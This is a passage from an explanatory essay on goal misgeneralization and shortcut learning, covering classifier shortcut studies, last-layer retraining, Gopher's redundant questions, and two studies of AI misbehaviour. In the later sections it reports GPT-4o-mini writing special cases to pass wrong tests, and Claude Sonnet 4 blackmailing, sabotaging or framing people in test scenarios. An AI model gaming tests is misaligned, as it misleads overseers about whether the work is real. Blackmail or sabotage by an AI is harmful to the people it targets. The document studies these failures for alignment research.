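When shape and colour disagree, colour matches the training label 65 percent of the time. The best possible classifier for these labels therefore always follows colour, and if its accuracy then collapses in the test, it has still done what its labels rewarded. The benchmark is useful for comparing methods that try to ignore colour. But it isn't evidence about correct feedback, because its labels, like the score in the boat race CoastRunners, rewarded the wrong behaviour. The same digits with their true labels would make a far better test, because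 shape would then always match the label.

### True labels that point to the right feature

Of the four classifiers that Shah and colleagues list, only the one for wolves and huskies survives the audit, and its training photographs gave no hint that snow was the wrong feature. Puli and colleagues ran a simulation without this weakness. They drew each label at random and then built the input around it, so no label could be wrong. The input consisted of 300 numbers:

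- One was the true feature, always equal to the label y.
- One was the shortcut, equal to 10y in about 90 percent of the training examples and to −10y in the rest.
- The other 298 were random noise.

They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 such examples, then tested it on 1,000 more in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time. A classifier that used only the true feature would have classified every example in both sets correctly. Theirs got every training example right but fewer than 40 percent of the test examples, even after 50,000 passes through the data. Its training loss had fallen to about one billionth, so incomplete training does not explain the errors.

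The researchers then split the test examples by whether the shortcut agreed with the label. Accuracy was about 90 percent when it agreed and 30 percent when it didn't.

The classifier got the 100 or so misleading training examples right by memorizing their noise. Squaring an example's 298 noise values and adding them up gives about 298. Multiplying the matching noise values of two different examples and adding up the products typically gives a number around 17 in size, equally likely to be positive or negative. The classifier can therefore add a little of each misleading example's noise to its weights, which corrects that example and has much less effect on any other. This doesn't help with new examples, because their noise is different.

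Puli and colleagues prove that the maximum-margin classifier almost certainly relies more on the shortcut than on the true feature if the shortcut misleads in fewer than a tenth of the training examples, and the shortcut and the number of noise values are both large enough. This happens because combining the shortcut with memorized noise takes smaller weights overall than relying mostly on the true feature. The proof also covers classifiers with fewer weights than training examples, like the one in the simulation. This matters because many researchers had blamed models' reliance on shortcuts on having too many weights.

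The simulation is a weaker example than CoinRun in one respect. The CoinRun agent did well on new levels like those it trained on, but the model here would score only about 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84% on new examples drawn the same way as its training examples, while the true feature allows 100%. Designers who held back some ordinary examples would have noticed the problem. Part of the failure is therefore overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning a rule.

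The labels were true by construction and contained enough information to identify the right feature. Puli and colleagues show this by changing only how the classifier chooses between solutions. They prove that a classifier required to have the same margin on every training example must put all its weight on the true feature. No combination of shortcut and noise produces exactly equal margins on 1,000 examples.

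They used this to design training methods whose penalty shrinks as an example's margin grows, then rises again once the margin passes a threshold. These methods reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks, without anyone marking which training examples contained the shortcut. They also found the original problem in neural networks, but experiments from 2023 don't show how often the vision models of 2026 take such shortcuts.

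Equal margins would not have helped in the example with two numbers, because every training point there has the same margin whatever the weights are. The remedy works only if the shortcut and the true feature disagree in some training examples.

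## Whether a learned shortcut counts as a goal

A classifier's feedback is easier to check than an agent's, but it is much harder to say whether a classifier has a goal. The CoinRun agent dodges enemies on its way past the coin, so it does appear to be pursuing a goal.

Langosco and colleagues regard the two kinds of failure as related, since in both a system works well in training and then fails competently. But they think skill and goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning. In a game, skill roughly means understanding how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to a reward function, so an agent can understand the game perfectly and still pursue the wrong reward. A classifier has no such environment to understand, so its mistakes are harder to classify as failures of skill or of goal. They point to adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly to make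 a network mislabel them. It is unclear whether these mistakes come from a defect in the network or from its reliance on patterns that really predict the label.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless list shortcut classifiers as goal misgeneralization. Their definition requires that brief tuning would get the system to do the intended task well, but they report no such tuning for these classifiers. Other researchers have tried something very close to this tuning on similar classifiers.

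### Retraining only the last layer

Most of an image network's layers turn a picture into a long list of numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks in the ordinary way on data with a shortcut. They then replaced the last layer with a new one, trained on a small set of examples in which the shortcut was useless. In Waterbirds, this set had equal numbers of each kind of bird on each background. The rest of the network stayed the same, so if the new layer does well, the features must already have contained the information it needs.

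The researchers tried this on two image tasks and two language tasks. The "worst group" in the table is the combination of label and shortcut on which a classifier was least accurate, such as waterbirds on land.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group, before and after retraining | Overall, before and after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
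| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a group such as Muslims | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |

Overall accuracy fell because the researchers weighted the groups as in the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer.

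In another experiment, they trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every bird had its usual background. When they tested it on mixed backgrounds, it classified 38.4 percent of its worst group correctly. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, it classified 94 percent of the harder kind of bird correctly, without retraining. A network trained on balanced backgrounds scored 94.7 percent. The first network had therefore learned to recognize the birds almost as well, although its training had not required it to.

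These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have been able to recognize birds before they saw Waterbirds. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on where a capability came from. Kirichenko and colleagues also got similar results without this earlier training. They made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, and the bottom image determined the label. When the top half always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and got nothing right in their worst group. Retraining the last layer still produced high accuracy when the bottom half showed a 7 or a 9, or a coat or a dress. It did not when the bottom half showed a car or a truck, so the networks had not learned that skill as well.

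Last-layer retraining works because it supplies missing information. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance of the examples used for retraining. Retraining brought no improvement when these examples had the same imbalance as the original training data, but it sharply raised accuracy in the worst-performing group when they were better balanced. *HSFM* (2026), which presents a newer method for dealing with shortcuts, also starts from the view that the fault often lies in the decision rule rather than in the features.

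Hill and colleagues also note that the standard Waterbirds dataset contains incorrect labels, which they left uncorrected. Models trained on it therefore don't learn from true labels alone, though the wrong labels are too few to explain an accuracy of 38.4 percent.

### Skin lesions with coloured patches

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical images. Nearly half of the harmless lesions in the dataset had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the cancerous ones did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancerous lesions without a patch from 64.4 to 85.8 percent.

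This is little evidence of a hidden skill, because accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch fell from 94.3 to 77.7 percent, and the average of the accuracies on cancers and harmless lesions rose only from 79 to 82 percent. In pictures without patches, the network had mostly become more likely to answer "cancer" and was hardly any better at telling cancers from harmless lesions.

The evidence that the original network relied on patches is also weaker than it seems. To test whether it did, Le and colleagues pasted patches onto pictures of cancerous lesions. If the network had treated a patch as a sign of a harmless lesion, its accuracy on these pictures should have dropped, but it was 65.0 percent, almost the same as without patches, though the pasted patches may not have looked enough like real ones. After retraining, accuracy on these pictures was 98.6 percent, much higher than for cancerous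 lesions without a patch, perhaps because the new last layer had learned to recognize pasted patches.

Le and colleagues also looked inside the network and found that retraining had removed the influence of parts that responded only to patches. But it had kept some parts that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Reweighting can't separate two features that the network has combined into one. The result of the tuning test is therefore clear for birds but doubtful for skin.

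### Is "detect snow" a goal?

The behaviour of Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf classifier is consistent with detecting snow and not with detecting wolves, so it meets two of Shah and colleagues' three conditions. The third condition is that brief tuning would have made it good at detecting wolves. Someone could test this by retraining it on photographs with snow behind half the wolves and half the huskies, but nobody has reported doing so.

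The Waterbirds networks have the skill, but they don't closely fit the description of a system doing the wrong task. Shah and colleagues say that in their main examples, the system should score nearly as well as possible on some non-trivial task. A network that only detected backgrounds would get every waterbird on land wrong. The ordinary Waterbirds network got most of them right, and even the one trained with a perfect shortcut got more than a third right in its worst group. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a label was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background, so the network used both but gave the background too much weight.

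The pictures with two halves come closest to meeting the whole definition. A network that relied entirely on the top half was doing a different task, and retraining showed that it could have done the intended one. As in CoinRun, though, the training data fitted both tasks equally well, and the bottom half was correct only because the researchers chose it.

Even so, calling the top half of a picture the network's goal adds nothing to our understanding of it. Consider the test that Langosco and colleagues borrowed from Orseau and colleagues, which asks whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a fixed rule does. The goal "answer 'wolf' when there is snow" and the rule "if there is snow, answer 'wolf'" predict exactly the same answer to every picture. If we consider them equally likely at the start, then

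p_agt = p_dev,

and the probability that the classifier is an agent stays at 0.5 however many pictures we show it. In CoinRun, by contrast, moving right requires jumping in one place and waiting in another. A short description of a goal can predict all these actions, whereas a fixed rule would need to list them.

"Detect snow" is therefore better described as a feature the classifier relies on than as a goal. The distinction also affects how much harm a failure can do. When a classifier that relies on snow fails, it mislabels a picture, but it doesn't act to find snow. Langosco and colleagues worry about agents because an agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad states.

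### Gopher asks for the value of 6

Language models fall between the two. Their training examples can be as easy to check as labelled pictures, but they produce long sequences of text in which each step affects the next.

The experiment with Gopher, the language model that asked "What's 6?", is a small example. In one of the ten sample dialogues, the computer has to evaluate −3 − f + q. It asks for f and q, learns that they are −9 and −8, and correctly answers −2. All ten samples had two unknowns, but Shah and colleagues tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number, and measured how likely it was to continue with a question or an answer.

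Gopher generally did the right thing with one or three unknowns, so it had learned something more general than "ask two questions". But it still asked a question when there were no unknowns. For 6 + 2, it asked a question and gave the total as 8 after the user answered. For 9 − 8, it asked "What's 8?" The rule that fits all these cases is to ask at least one question before answering.

In the written description at the start of the prompt, the researchers told the computer to answer once it knew every variable, and they included expressions with "zero or more unknown variables". This shows that they wanted the computer to answer immediately when there were no unknowns.

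But the description was also part of the material Gopher had to learn from, so the prompt as a whole did not leave the goal open. The ten dialogues alone would have left it open, as the CoinRun levels did. Gopher followed the pattern in the examples instead of an instruction that explicitly covered the case. The experiment is therefore more like the rebuilt keys-and-chests game, in which the training mazes contained some information about the right goal but not enough to change what the agent learned.

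One could object that nobody trained Gopher on this task. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, and Gopher's training had rewarded it for predicting text. On this view, the ten dialogues were the beginning of a document rather than feedback, and "What's 6?" was Gopher's prediction of how the document continued. Shah and colleagues can reply that their definition applies to any process that learns from examples, including examples in a prompt. The reply is reasonable, but "correct feedback" then means only that the examples were correct, since Gopher never received a reward for asking or answering.

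Gopher clearly had most of the skill it needed, since it gave the right total immediately after its redundant question. It made other mistakes, such as giving the value of 6 + u as −4 instead of 2 when u was −4, but that arithmetic error doesn't explain the redundant questions. The easiest way to confirm the capability would be to add a sample dialogue without unknowns to the prompt, which counts as tuning under the definition.

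### Honest code with suspicious reasoning

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) report a more troubling result in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems and some tests that the program should pass, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, for example by adding a special case that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

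The training data came from the model itself:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases. It cheated 28 percent of the time.
2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, chose honest ones, and filtered out any remaining cheats. This left 146 solutions with the reasoning that the model had written before each one.
3. They removed the instruction to cheat and trained the model on what was left.

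After training, the model cheated significantly more often on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in during training, the model cheated less. GPT-4o also cheated more after training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the instruction. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot before training, cheated less afterward, but still more than when the instruction stayed in.

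The labels were perfect only for the final programs. An AI judge checked whether each solution was a cheat, and a researcher who read many of the samples removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. But the model was trained on the reasoning too, and much of that reasoning came from a model trying to follow an instruction to cheat. Half of it mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that one was wrong. In one sample, the model considered adding a special case for the wrong tests before deciding to write the correct program first. Training made such reasoning more likely, and a model that reasons about cheating may go on to cheat.

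Even the final programs were not all correct. One of the ten randomly chosen samples published with the post should count the swaps of neighbouring numbers needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it counts the wrong pairs. For the list 0, 1, which is already sorted, it returns 1 instead of 0. This is an ordinary bug that probably had little to do with the cheating, but the filter removed only cheats, so bugs like this could remain.

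The researchers distinguish their result from goal misgeneralization because the training problems were at least as varied as the test problems. The feedback was also not correct, since the training text as a whole encouraged the kind of thinking that leads to cheating. The result resembles Google's misplaced penalty, which also affected a model's reasoning when the designers had meant to affect only its actions.

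An obvious follow-up would be to train on the programs without the reasoning. If cheating still increased, something subtler than the visible text would have to explain it. A research abstract quoted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* reports a precedent in which one model passed a trait to another through data stripped of every reference to that trait, though not when the two started from different base models. Azarbal and colleagues' effect did carry over to other models, so they conclude that this kind of transfer can't be the whole explanation, though it may have contributed in GPT-4o-mini.

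### Refusals with and without reasons

A reader of the post wondered whether the same trick would work for good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at the AI company Anthropic that suggest it does. In the experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 faced fictional situations where it could pursue an assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22 percent of the time.

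The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 examples of similar situations. An AI judge had checked that the assistant refused the unethical option in each one. This training reduced the rate only to 15 percent. They then generated new examples with added instructions to respect rules and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. In these examples, the assistant again refused every time but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

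Both sets of examples were correct in the one respect the judge checked, but they showed different reasoning. Without the added instructions, the assistant's responses were more likely to ignore the unethical option than to explain what was wrong with it. In one printed example, the assistant rejects sabotage but first lists the reasons a rival system's success would be dangerous. A model can evidently learn quite different lessons from a good refusal, depending on the text around it.

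Success on these tests was also a poor predictor of behaviour elsewhere. Training on situations like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such situations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on situations like those in the test.

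A different dataset worked better. It shows a user facing an ethical dilemma and the assistant giving advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation itself. It improved the test result as much as the largest set of refusals did, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it did better on an audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent.

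The model already misbehaved before it was trained on the correct examples, so these experiments do not show it learning a wrong goal from them. Kutasov and colleagues think the misbehaviour came mainly from the model's original training on large amounts of text, including science fiction about badly behaved AI, and that later safety training had left a gap. The examples of refusals failed to remove this existing tendency. In CoinRun, however, the agent learned its habit of running right during the training whose rewards the researchers checked.

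Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, isolated the effect of earlier training. They trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how a model should behave, and only then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could learn different values, depending on which specification the documents had described, so the examples alone did not determine the values. But the researchers had deliberately put the difference into the documents, so a model that adopted the values described there had learned what they were trying to teach it.
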